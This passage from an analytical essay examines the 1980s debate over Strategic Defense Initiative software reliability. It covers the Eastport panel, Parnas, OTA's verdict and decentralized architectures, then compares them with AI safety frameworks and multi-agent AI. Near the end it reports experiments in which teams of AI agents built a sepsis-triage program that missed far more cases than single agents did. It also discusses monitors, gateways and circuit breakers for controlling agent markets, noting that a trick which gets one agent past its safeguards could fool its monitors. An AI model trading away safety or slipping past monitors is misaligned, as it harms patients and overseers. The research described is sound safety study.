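A second difference concerned the goal. Adams traces part of the confusion over the software to two readings of Reagan's speech. Parnas took the words "impotent and obsolete" at face value, while Cohen would have counted any progress toward a complete defense as a major accomplishment. The panel's report fits Cohen's reading. The panel members did not expect the deployments of the 1990s to be nearly perfect. They thought these deployments would mainly make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. They also thought that by 2000 to 2010 a defense could be good enough that no Soviet planner could reasonably count on success.

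Aiming only to make an attacker uncertain simplifies the software problem, because a defense can do that even if its owners are also uncertain whether it will work. But the panel still disagreed with Parnas, because it also wrote that strategic defense required a "very high level of reliability" and that a trustworthy system was possible. Parnas had said that nobody could have that kind of confidence in the software.

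### The SDIO's memorandum and the exchange in *Science*

The SDIO released the report in February 1986 with a covering memorandum. The memorandum quoted the main conclusion at length as the essence of the report, including the passage that called battle management the "paramount" problem of strategic defense. The office wrote that this agreed with its own assessment that battle management was potentially the "long pole in the tent", an idiom for the part of a project that delays all the rest. The SDIO also quoted the report's criticism of the applique approach and its advice to develop architecture and battle management together.

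The memorandum marks a change from Offutt's reply seven months earlier, since the office was now circulating advice not to wait for new ways of programming. The change lasted, at least in official documents, into June 1987, when the SDIO's report to Congress listed the advantages of decentralization. Adams reproduces that list, which follows the panel's almost point for point.

The argument then moved to the journal *Science*, which in 1986 published an article by the journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop and letters from Lin and Parnas. Cohen and Seitz replied for the panel in *Star Wars Software* (1986). They complained that Lin and Parnas, "each according to his own crusade", were responding to their own concerns rather than to Waldrop or the panel's report. Lin had raised the issue of deterrence as the program's primary goal. Cohen and Seitz answered that the word appeared only three times in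 the report, once in a quotation from a White House paper and twice in reference to offensive weapons. They wrote that their charter covered technical and management questions and did not include proposing national policy.

The panel members were right about the charter, and someone who objects to a national goal should take it up with the government. But counting how often a word appears does not show whether the panel relied on the idea. The members had written that early deployments would matter largely because they added to Soviet uncertainty about an attack, which amounts to deterrence. They could hardly have avoided some such assumption, because whether software is good enough depends on what people want it to do. A panel that judges it feasible must have a goal in mind, even if somebody else chose that goal. The word "crusade" describes the critics' motives and does not answer their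 arguments.

### The Office of Technology Assessment's verdict

When Congress funded the government for fiscal year 1986, it told the Office of Technology Assessment to study whether missile defense was feasible and to include an analysis of the software. OTA's advisory panel included Parnas, one of the SDIO's best-known critics; Seitz, who co-wrote the Eastport report; and Vyssotsky. OTA alone was responsible for the conclusions. In January 1987 it also held a workshop on the software, where developers who had worked on SAFEGUARD, telephone switching and other large systems agreed unanimously that nobody should start writing the programs before the requirements were clearly stated.

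OTA published its findings in May 1988. It judged that there was a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It was also unsure whether the software would pass the more realistic tests possible in peacetime. Its reasons were the complexity of the software, the changing requirements and the novelty of the technology that the programs would control. It expected little help from software engineering, which was improving slowly. Its observation that existing large systems had become highly dependable only after extensive use was very close to Parnas's second premise.

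The SDIO was by then proposing to deploy the defense in phases, and OTA's judgment varied somewhat between phases. The first phase, which OTA thought might be possible between 1995 and 2000, would have an easier job. Its satellites would be so far apart that most targets would be within range of only one, and each satellite could usually fire without coordinating with the others. This is close to the independence the Eastport panel wanted. OTA still saw a significant probability of catastrophic failure in the first battle, but it allowed that the risk might seem acceptable because such a limited defense would not change the strategic balance much.

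The second phase, perhaps between 2000 and 2010, would have to track hundreds of thousands of objects or more. OTA thought that a defense against missiles in every part of their flight would probably be the most complex system ever built, and that there was no precedent for estimating how likely it was to work the first time. The third phase would add lasers that had to be aimed very precisely, but the software problem would not be very different. OTA thought the President and Congress should decide whether to accept the risk.

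In its chapter on software, OTA explained why nobody could replace these judgments with numbers. It considered trustworthiness the software's most important quality and credited Parnas with a possible way to express it: the probability that an unacceptable flaw remains after testing is less than, say, 1 in 1,000. To estimate that probability, testers would start the program in randomly chosen internal states, feed it randomly chosen inputs and count the catastrophic results. They would need to know the full range of possible inputs and be able to recognize a catastrophe. For a missile defense, the inputs include the enemy's countermeasures and the effects of nuclear explosions on the sensors, which Parnas said nobody would know.

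The Eastport panel had called the ability to evolve during service perhaps the most fundamental requirement, but had only touched on the difficulty of meeting it. OTA agreed that the software would need continual change and pointed out that the Soviet Union would partly control the pace, since each new countermeasure might require new code. After every change, the system would have to pass its tests again before anyone could have confidence in it. Experience with complex programs also suggested that changes eventually introduce errors faster than programmers can remove them, and then the only remedy is to write new software.

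OTA gave only limited support to the panel's central claim that a suitable architecture could solve the software problem. It accepted that a simpler architecture might make the software more dependable but found no way to say by how much. Some people argued that a suitable architecture could keep the programs no larger than the largest already in existence, but none of the designs proposed by then for the later phases appeared to achieve this. OTA found "concepts, but so far no genuine designs" for dividing the battle among local networks of sensors and weapons. More than two years after the Eastport report, no one had produced the feasible architecture that the panel was convinced existed, at least for the more ambitious versions of the defense.

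SDIO officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They added that the armed forces had deployed earlier systems, such as the Minuteman missile and the Navy's AEGIS, without testing them completely. OTA acknowledged that both superpowers based deterrence on weapons they had never fully tested. But AEGIS is a poor example of success. OTA noted that the AEGIS developers had worked under looser constraints than SDI would impose, and that nobody yet knew how well the system would do in battle.

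OTA's position was much closer to Parnas's than to the Eastport panel's, but it did not adopt his conclusion. He had said that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software, while OTA said that questions about its dependability might always remain and that failure was a serious possibility. It also reported the views of developers with a middle position, who thought the software worth attempting in stages if the government was prepared to stop should nobody be able to show that the system was trustworthy. OTA's caution was appropriate. There was no measure of trustworthiness, which weakened the panel's case for optimism and also kept OTA from quantifying the risk of failure.

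OTA delivered a classified version of the report to Congress at the end of August 1987, then spent months negotiating with the Department of Defense over what it could publish. The public version lacks the three chapters on countermeasures and on attacks against the system. *Catastrophic Failure*, a sharply worded Los Angeles Times piece from April 1988, reported that the Pentagon had responded to an early newspaper summary by saying that some of the most damaging criticisms relied on old information. According to OTA's preface, however, the SDIO had helped to revise the entire report and had supplied comments and new information on the final drafts, and OTA considered the result reasonably up to date. Newer information would have made little difference to the findings on software anyway, because OTA drew them mostly from decades of experience with other large systems.

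## How reliable the system had to be

Frederick Brooks asked, "How good is good enough?" Adams quotes Parnas's answer, from a letter to the magazine *Computer*, that the system is good enough only if people can be very sure how well it works, and especially that it will not fail catastrophically. Parnas was asking for confidence about the system's performance, whatever its level. How much confidence is enough depends on what a country means to do with the defense, and the two sides often had different purposes in mind.

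### Replacing deterrence or adding to it

In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI"), Parnas (1987) recalled hearing, when the Department of Defense invited him onto the panel in May 1985, that SDI was a way out of the arms race. He heard that it would destroy nuclear weapons in flight, make them "impotent and obsolete" and end people's fear of them. He took this seriously enough to cite Reagan's request in his resignation letter (The New York Times, 1985).

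That goal requires very reliable software. Under deterrence, each side holds back because the other could retaliate. A government that gave up its missiles and relied on a defense would have no protection if the software failed, so it would need to be sure of the software beforehand. Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, called Reagan's goal laudable but argued that an untrustworthy defense would not let the country abandon deterrence.

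The SDIO told the Office of Technology Assessment that it had never embraced the goal of a leakproof shield and that, in its view, neither had Reagan. Its planned first phase would make Soviet planners less sure how an attack would turn out, and the second would keep them from destroying many military targets. Only the third was supposed to eliminate the threat from ballistic missiles. The Eastport Study Group had similar expectations of the early deployments, and even for the decade after 2000 it wrote only that the United States would no longer have to depend "solely" on offensive deterrence.

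McCarthy, too, had the smaller goal in mind. He wrote in *Computing for SDI* that "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect", and in *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985) that complete protection would be great and partial protection would be good.

Even a defense of doubtful reliability can serve the smaller goal, and because the United States would keep its missiles, a software failure would not leave it helpless. Parnas's argument about trust has much less force here, so he needed a different argument to oppose this kind of defense. Parnas (1987) gave one in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, an interview with *Peace Magazine*. He said that even developing the technology was dangerous because it would stimulate countermeasures and more nuclear weapons. A software engineer has no special authority on that claim, which is about how the Soviet Union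 would react.

*SDI: Two Views of Professional Responsibility* (Cohen and Parnas, 1987) shows the same shift. It presents a case for building SDI on defense grounds and a case for canceling it because it would be destabilizing. Each position implies a view of what an expert owes the public. Cohen had already argued in *Science* that national policy lay outside his panel's charter, and an adviser who thinks so can work toward whatever goal the government picks. Parnas thought the public was being misled about what the system could do, and he saw that as a reason to leave and say so.

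The choice of goal also changes what counts as success in a battle. OTA worked through a case in which 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defense has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it assigns them at random, each warhead has an even chance of getting through, and about 312 targets survive (half of the first group and an eighth of the second). Under the tactic that the SDIO called adaptive preferential defense, computers would first protect the targets facing a single warhead. That saves all 500 and leaves 500 interceptors, enough to save another 166 targets at three apiece.

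Half of the warheads get through whether the targets are missile silos or cities. Saving 666 silos preserves a large force for retaliation, but if the targets are cities, the country has lost a third of them. So a defense that would be useless for Reagan's purpose could be quite good for the SDIO's first phase. The smaller goal makes failure easier to bear, but it does not necessarily make the programs simpler. For this tactic, the software must work out where each warhead is going and tell warheads from decoys, and OTA noted that nobody had yet shown that the first-phase sensors could tell them apart.

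### Average performance and total failure

Both sides tended to discuss reliability as the percentage of missiles stopped. Adams points out that if 10,000 missiles were launched against a defense that was 99.9 percent effective, ten bombs would still arrive. This is a fair objection to a promise of complete safety, but it doesn't address the failure that worried Parnas most.

Suppose an enemy launches 10,000 warheads. One defense always stops 90 percent of them, so 1,000 get through. Another stops 99 percent when it works but has a 10 percent chance of failing completely, so the average number that get through is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,090. The averages are nearly equal, but there would be only one battle, and with the second defense either 100 or 10,000 warheads would get through. The country relying on it would not know which until the attack, whereas with the first defense it would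 know roughly what to expect, terrible as that is.

An attacker can get past the first system by sending ten warheads for every one that needs to arrive. Against the second, nine attacks in ten would achieve almost nothing. The second is therefore probably the better deterrent, even though it gives a country much less reason to give up its own missiles. McCarthy could therefore be right about whether such a defense would deter an attack even if Parnas is right about whether it could replace deterrence.

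In the example, the average number of warheads that get through also depends heavily on the chance of total failure. If that chance is *p*, and the system otherwise stops 99 percent of warheads, the average is 100 + 9,900*p*. Each percentage point of *p* adds 99 warheads, about as many as get through when the system works. Once *p* is above roughly 1 percent, total failure adds more to the average than ordinary misses do, and better interceptors do little to help. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the figure OTA used to illustrate Parnas's idea of trustworthiness, the average falls to about 110.

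The percentages that SDI's supporters quoted apply only if the system works. Three layers that each stop 80 percent of what reaches them would let through 0.8 percent, or 80 warheads out of 10,000. If that system also had a 10 percent chance of total failure, the average number getting through would rise to 1,072. These calculations require knowing *p*, the probability of total failure, and Parnas argued that nobody could know it.

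In a letter to the *Stanford Daily*, McCarthy (1987) gave a reason to think that *p* would be small. He wrote that the system might work perfectly in an attack even with some bugs left in it, because the remaining bugs in a well-tested program are unlikely to show up in a single attack. He was right that bugs in large systems sometimes stay hidden for years, and a half-hour battle would take the software through only a tiny fraction of its possible states. But the argument works only if the attack resembles the tests. A massive nuclear attack would put the computers in the conditions that the testers knew least about, and the enemy would have good reason to look for conditions they had missed.

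Percentages also caused confusion. Alongside the missile example, Adams gives a projection that a real-time program of one million lines would reach a "reliability level" of 99.9 percent after about seven and a half years. The projection comes from a curve of errors found and fixed over time, so the 99.9 percent seems to measure progress in removing errors. It does not measure the share of missiles the defense would stop or the chance that it would work at all. A program could reach 99.9 percent on that curve and still contain an error that disables the whole system.

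### Moving the goal and demanding perfection

Critics accused SDI's defenders of lowering the standard until the program could meet it. An article in *The New York Review of Books* complained that as belief in a perfect shield faded, people advanced "all manner of justifications" for continuing the program. Parnas told *Peace Magazine* that scientists had defended SDI to him as good for their laboratories, even though they knew the version Reagan had described "isn't real."

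The dates do not support the simplest version of this charge, that the smaller goal was invented to answer Parnas. The Eastport report quotes a White House pamphlet from January 1985, four months before Parnas joined the panel, that already gave SDI's purpose as finding technologies with potential for "strengthening deterrence". In his 1983 speech, Reagan had called eliminating the missile threat an "ultimate goal", which leaves room for lesser goals along the way.

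A narrower version of the charge seems right to me, or at least hard to escape on this evidence: the program's supporters used two goals at once, ending the nuclear threat and complicating Soviet planning. Parnas heard the first in May 1985, when the second was already in print. The SDIO told Congress in 1987 that it had kept the same goal from the beginning, research that "could help to eliminate the threat of ballistic missiles" and increase security. Almost any defense would satisfy that wording. Building a modest system for a modest purpose is fine, but if supporters use the prospect of ending the nuclear threat to win backing, they cannot answer doubts about trust by saying that they only ever meant to complicate Soviet planning.

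Supporters replied that the critics were demanding perfection, and some critics were. Hogg (1985), writing from the University of Toronto in an online discussion, argued that even a "small" leakage onto cities was unacceptable and that the battle-management software therefore had to be perfect. That conclusion does not follow, because many software errors would let no warheads through, and perfect software would not stop an interceptor from missing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Controversy over 'Star Wars', CON* also stressed how hard it would be to intercept nearly 100 percent of the weapons. This is a good argument against a shield over cities, but it does not work well against a defense of missile silos.

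The reply does not work against Parnas, who accepted that the software would contain errors and was willing to express trustworthiness as a probability greater than zero. McCarthy replied that no strategy offers perfect safety, which is true, and deterrence could also fail catastrophically. A fair test would compare the risk of relying on the defense with the risk of continuing to rely on retaliation, but that comparison requires some estimate of how likely the defense is to fail. Even the Heritage Foundation's pro-SDI *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* lists demonstrating reliability among the most important design goals, since otherwise American leaders "could not be sure" that SDI would work in war.

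The SDIO never specified numerically how confident it should be that a defense would work. OTA reports that the SDIO had adopted the "Nitze criteria", which required a defense to be militarily effective, able to survive attack, and easier to maintain than to defeat. A system could appear to meet all three criteria without anyone knowing how likely it was to fail completely.

### The standards AI developers set

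AI developers also work with two standards, and the one for ordinary mistakes is loose. OpenAI has long shown ChatGPT users a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes and that they should check important information. A loose standard is reasonable for errors such as a wrong date or a clumsy summary, because users can often catch them and the harm is usually small. People can judge such a product by its average performance, as they can the telephone network.

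AI developers have written safety frameworks to address the worst outcomes. These documents list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model must have before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" and calls for a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and committed to publishing regular reports on its models' risks.

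None of these three frameworks states a tolerable probability of catastrophe. Their thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer is supposed to add safeguards, but the threshold does not specify how often those safeguards may fail.

xAI did set numbers in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. One of them requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted queries in a test. The company can check this, which is a real advantage over a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". But it is a measure of average performance, much like the percentage of warheads stopped. A model that passes might fail only on harmless borderline questions, or it might fail reliably for anyone who has found the right wording.

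Developers who estimate the chance of disaster tend to use words rather than numbers. In a pilot report of October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions to be "very low, but not completely negligible". OTA had similarly written of a "significant probability" that SDI would fail. Both used words because nobody had a good way to measure the probability. A made-up number would be no better, but one reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, and for harms as large as those in these frameworks the difference is enormous.

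Vague standards also make it hard to tell whether a developer has lowered them. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The announcement is useful, since the SDIO's critics had to piece together its change of emphasis from speeches and pamphlets. But OpenAI has not stated a limit for that risk, so outsiders cannot check its judgment against one.

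## Decentralized architecture

Nobody could measure the chance that a missile defense would fail completely, but the Eastport Study Group thought designers could make total failure less likely by dividing the system into parts that would fail separately. It pointed out that an army does not run every soldier's actions through the commander-in-chief, and it saw no reason to control a missile defense that way. The group was rejecting the usual picture of SDI. An article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, for example, began with the claim that the defense would have to respond "as a single organism", coordinating perhaps millions of actions to the millisecond.

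### A chain of command in orbit

The panel pictured its preferred design as a tree, with the human command authority as the root, the battle-management computers as the branches, and the sensors and weapons as the leaves. Each sensor or weapon has enough computing power for its own job but does not coordinate with the others. For example, a sensor ordered to search an area for a particular signal would point itself, process the images and send back a few measurements instead of the images.

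Several sensor and weapon satellites within a few hundred kilometers of one another make up a "battle group". When missiles start to rise beneath a group, its satellites exchange observations perhaps every 10 milliseconds, because two views of a missile from different angles fix its position better than one. The group chooses its targets and sends a condensed picture to the next level up. Computers there combine the pictures from many groups with data from sensors in high orbits, and the command authority receives a summary of the whole attack, updated every second or so at most. Orders travel the other way, with each level turning a commander's general instruction into more detailed ones.

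This division of labor works because missiles are slow compared with radio signals. A warhead moving at 7 kilometers per second needs almost five minutes to cover 2,000 kilometers, the range the panel assumed for a space weapon. A radio signal covers that distance in less than a hundredth of a second. Distant events cannot affect a battle group for some time, so the computers that coordinate large areas can work more slowly than those that coordinate small ones. The groups would keep changing as the satellites moved along different orbits.

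The panel also contrasted the defense with a bank. A bank's computers must keep one consistent record of all transactions, because losing even the smallest one makes the record wrong. A defense can tolerate gaps and disagreements in its data. A group of satellites needs good information about the missiles it can reach, but not an exact list of those on the other side of the world.

The panel wanted to keep the release of weapons under central command, so a decentralized defense would not be free to start shooting on its own. It thought designers could make it as hard for one battle group to get permission to fire as for the entire system. Commanders could also arm only some of the groups, to match the size of the attack. But every group would depend on the central release order, and if it never arrived, none of them would fire, however well each worked.

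### What the panel expected to gain

The main gain was simpler software. Without a central file on every object in flight, the system would send less data, and its programs would have looser deadlines. The panel also thought people could test one group and draw conclusions about the rest.

The design would also limit damage. If radiation from a nearby nuclear explosion wiped one platform's memory, the others would keep working while it rebuilt its records from fresh sensor data. An error in one group's software would affect only that group. If different companies built different groups, the groups would be less likely to share errors or be defeated by the same enemy trick.

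Finally, the system could grow and change. Adding groups would not require more computing power in each. The panel recommended starting with a core set of rules for exchanging information, so that engineers could add new sensors and weapons later, much as people attach new equipment to a personal computer through standard connections. The panel admitted that designing such "open systems" was still a research topic.

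A decentralized architecture involves a tradeoff between simplicity and diversity. Engineers have only one program to write if every platform runs the same one, but then all the platforms share its errors. Shared errors are less likely if rival companies write different programs, but somebody has to make those programs work together.

The panel could not decide how many platforms the defense should be divided among. It asked whether there should be 40,000 platforms of 100 kilograms each or 400 of 10,000 kilograms, with the same total weight. More platforms would probably survive an attack better and would be closer to their targets on average. But the panel had no good quantitative argument for any particular number and left the question to the SDIO.

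### The cost of shooting twice

Independent platforms will sometimes fire at the same missile and leave another alone. The panel studied this "double shooting" in the boost phase. Its preliminary analysis and simulations suggested that if each platform chose targets using only its own sensor data, the defense would need about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated one to destroy the same number of missiles. Needing these extra shots would be a small drawback compared with relying on software that might never work.

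The panel's chapter on architecture does not give the share of missiles that the simulated defense destroyed, and the price depends heavily on it. A simple model shows how much (it is this reference's own illustration, not the panel's). Suppose that every shot kills its target, that each platform picks a target at random, and that no platform knows what the others have picked. If there are *N* missiles and *k* shots per missile, a given missile escapes all the shots with probability (1 − 1/*N*)^(*kN*), which is very close to e^(−*k*) when *N* is large. The defense therefore destroys a fraction 1 − e^(−*k*) of the missiles. To destroy a fraction *f*, it needs −ln(1 − *f*) shots per missile, while a perfectly coordinated defense needs only *f*. For an attack by 1,000 missiles, the numbers are:

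| Missiles destroyed | Shots with perfect coordination | Shots with random choice | Extra shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 333 | 405 | 22% |
| 500 | 500 | 693 | 39% |
| 750 | 750 | 1,386 | 85% |
| 900 | 900 | 2,303 | 156% |
| 990 | 990 | 4,605 | 365% |

Choosing targets at random takes about 20 percent more shots than perfect coordination only when the defense destroys roughly a third of the missiles. To destroy 90 percent, it takes about 2.6 times as many, because most of the later shots go to missiles that another platform has already hit.

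Platforms that use their own sensor data should do better than platforms that choose targets at random. They are in different places, so if each fires at the nearest missile, their choices will tend to spread out. Two platforms that choose at random between two missiles will pick the same one half the time, but if one platform is above each missile and both fire at the nearest, they will always pick different ones.

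Imperfect weapons also narrow the gap between coordinated and random targeting, because a coordinated defense would fire at some missiles twice anyway. If each shot has an even chance of destroying its target, a perfectly coordinated defense needs 2,000 shots to destroy 750 of the 1,000 missiles, and one that chooses targets at random needs about 2,770. Random choice therefore takes 39 percent more shots, compared with 85 percent more when the weapons are perfect.

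Pausing to see which missiles are left would help even more. With perfect weapons, the defense could fire 884 random shots, look, and fire another 586 at the survivors, destroying 900 missiles with 1,470 shots instead of 2,303. But an interceptor rocket needs about four minutes to fly 2,000 kilometers, and the boost phase lasts only a few minutes, so there might be no time for a second round.

However, an attacker can make the platforms' target selections more alike by launching from a small area. The panel calculated that each platform could cover about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. If all the missiles rose from one place, only about 2.5 percent of the platforms could reach them during the boost phase, and those platforms would detect much the same missiles. If they also ran the same program, they might select the same targets, which would be worse than selecting at random.

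The panel's 20 percent is therefore believable for a boost-phase defense that stops a modest share of the missiles, which is about what the panel expected of the first deployments, but it would be much harder to believe for one that stops nearly all of them. Extra shots are also expensive, because with 2.5 percent of the force in range, the United States would have to put 40 interceptors in orbit for each additional one it wanted over the launch site.

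### Coordination in midcourse

The panel concluded that every phase of the defense could work with loose coordination and without a significant loss in performance, but its figure covers only the boost phase. Its plan for midcourse, when warheads and decoys coast through space, was more ambitious. Computers would project the warheads' paths, identify areas that too many were heading for, and give those warheads priority so that they would not overwhelm the ground defenses there. This requires information from a large region, which computers near the top of the hierarchy would have to process.

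The panel thought this kind of coordination could substantially reduce the number of warheads that got through. In a later example from the Office of Technology Assessment, coordinated interceptors saved 666 targets and the same number of uncoordinated ones saved about 312, which suggests that the benefit can be far larger than 20 percent. Midcourse also allows more time for the calculations, because it lasts 20 to 30 minutes for intercontinental missiles.

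But the panel admitted that this midcourse coordination would be "difficult to test directly" and that testers would have to rely on simulations. This is a serious gap in the case for decentralization. Designers could leave the coordination out and let more warheads through, which might be acceptable for a defense meant only to complicate Soviet planning. If they included it, the defense would be better, but they could not test its most valuable software in the way the panel had recommended.

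### Parnas's objections to decentralization

Parnas wrote his essays before the panel reported, but several of his objections apply to its design. One is that spreading the software over many platforms does not eliminate it. As Adams summarizes the argument, each weapon system would still need complex software to run its own sensors and weapons. Many contractors would write these programs and keep changing them independently. Fitting programs together gets harder as a project grows, especially when the connections between them keep changing.

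This weakens the panel's claim of simplicity but does not refute it. A battle group would not need a record of every object in the sky, which removes a large and difficult program. It would still have to find missiles, track them, predict their paths, hit them, and tell warheads from decoys in midcourse. The software needs assumptions about the enemy for these tasks, and an assumption that is wrong for one group is likely to be wrong for the others.

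Parnas also told the Senate that redundancy, or having spare parts ready to take over, works well when components fail independently but does little about design errors. A second copy of a program contains the same design errors as the first. Spare equipment is also very expensive in space. The panel's answer was diversity, since different companies would probably make different mistakes. That is a reasonable hope for programming errors, but all the companies would be working from the same incomplete knowledge of Soviet decoys.

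Supporters sometimes answered a cruder objection than Parnas's. The Heritage Foundation argued in 1989 that critics assumed a single software package running on the computers of a ground command center, and that many small computers with separate programs would be less vulnerable to catastrophic failure. This is right about a bomb on the command center or a crash of its main computer, but it does not answer Parnas's objections about shared design errors and unknown enemy tactics.

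### Brilliant Pebbles

The SDIO took up a version of the idea in Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for small orbiting interceptors that would find their own targets. By the time Adams wrote in June 1990, Brilliant Pebbles had replaced the earlier space-based interceptor in the first-phase plan. The Heritage Foundation's *Brilliant Pebbles*, a supporter's account, describes thousands of rockets about 400 miles up, each no more than 40 inches long. According to a history by Donald Baucom of the Missile Defense Agency, each would carry its own sensors and destroy a missile by colliding with it, and the designers relied mostly on technology already on the market or in military use.

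This was close to the small end of the range the panel had considered. Each pebble combined a sensor, a weapon and a computer, so losing one would matter little, and the SDIO could add more without redesigning the rest.

The interceptors' job became easier in January 1991, when President George H. W. Bush redirected the program toward limited missile strikes. In a small attack, it hardly matters if several interceptors shoot at the same missile. If 100 interceptors are in range of ten missiles and each picks one at random, the chance that a particular missile survives is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000, assuming every shot destroys its target. An error in the software that all the interceptors shared would be as dangerous as before.

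Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, to review the SDIO's evidence that the pebbles would be effective. In *Estimates of Brilliant Pebbles' Effectiveness Are Based on Many Unproven Assumptions*, GAO (1992) reported that much of that evidence came from computer simulations. The simulations indicated that the system would give the desired protection if engineers could design, build and deploy it to work as planned. The SDIO was also using them to improve the design.

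That was a sensible question for an early stage of development, since there is no point in building a system that would be inadequate even if it worked. But it assumed what Parnas had doubted, that the system would work. A simulation that assumes the interceptors work as planned gives no evidence that they will. Flight tests could have supplied some, and the SDIO carried out seven between January 1990 and March 1992 with early versions of three kinds of interceptor, including Brilliant Pebbles. In September 1992, the GAO found that the SDIO had overstated some of its claims about those tests.

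President Clinton's defense secretary declared the "end of the Star Wars era" in May 1993 and renamed the SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. The GAO reported that the Defense Department had cut funding for Brilliant Pebbles and turned it from a weapon it intended to buy into a technology project. Baucom attributes the program's cancellation to opposition in Congress and the Clinton administration's lack of interest. The United States never deployed the pebbles, so their history does not show whether thousands of independent interceptors would have been trustworthy.

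### Dividing AI among many systems

In 2019, K. Eric Drexler proposed a similar division of labor for AI in a model called Comprehensive AI Services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) summarizes the model's main claim, which is that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent.

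Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has general intelligence on its own. One agent might gather a company's filings, a second extract the figures, and a third analyze the trends, while a fourth assigns the work and writes the report. Businesses have reason to build such groups because a cheap specialist is often good enough, and the most capable model costs more than the task is worth.

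The Eastport panel wanted decentralization because it would make the system easier to trust. Tomašev and colleagues expect decentralization to happen anyway and are worried about it. A group of agents may acquire abilities that nobody tested for, and when many agents contribute to a harmful result, it is hard to establish who was responsible. They therefore want agents to work inside a controlled market. Gates would separate the market from the open internet and from critical infrastructure, and automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop activity that looked dangerous. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. An agent that runs code would have to go through a monitored gateway to call one that has access to data.

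The paper suggests that, with such rules in place, a system of many agents might be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because overseers could regulate visible transactions instead of hidden reasoning. This argument has some merit, since overseers can log, delay or block a message between two agents but cannot easily do the same to a thought inside one model. However, the log records only what the agents sent each other, and each agent's own reasoning is still opaque.

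Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: market design, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They write that the layers together would be robust enough if their failures were "largely uncorrelated", a condition familiar from the SDI debate, but they do not show that the failures would be uncorrelated. They also observe that agents may be copies of a single model, which they count as an advantage because it could reduce conflict within the group. But copies are also likely to share weaknesses, and a trick that gets one agent past its own safeguards may work on the agents assigned to monitor it.

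### Experiments with teams of agents

By late 2026, researchers could directly compare groups of AI agents with single agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming job to one agent and to a team of nine copies of the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight programmers, who could not message one another.

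In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both requirements, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, would bring the average cost to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

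Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, with the safety goal of keeping out misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer could not have predicted the team's behavior from the single agent's, or from the same team's behavior on a different task.

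Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents, which scored about 24 points higher on average. The difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for the three behaviors. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker in the news task, where the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

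Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents, in the worst runs as well as on average. In the news task, it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. An independent ethics lead also helped teams that wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients.

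The study's finding applies more directly to AI services than to the Eastport design. Each programmer in the study built one piece of a program that was useless without the other pieces, so somebody had to check the whole program. In the Eastport design, each battle group was supposed to do a complete job in its own area. An AI system that assigns data collection to one agent and analysis to another is much more like the team of programmers, and dividing the work this way can leave nobody responsible for whether the result is safe.

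Another problem is that agents serving different people compete for the same resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had an agent. The coordinator outperformed the teams in all four simulated settings, which covered 77 scenarios.

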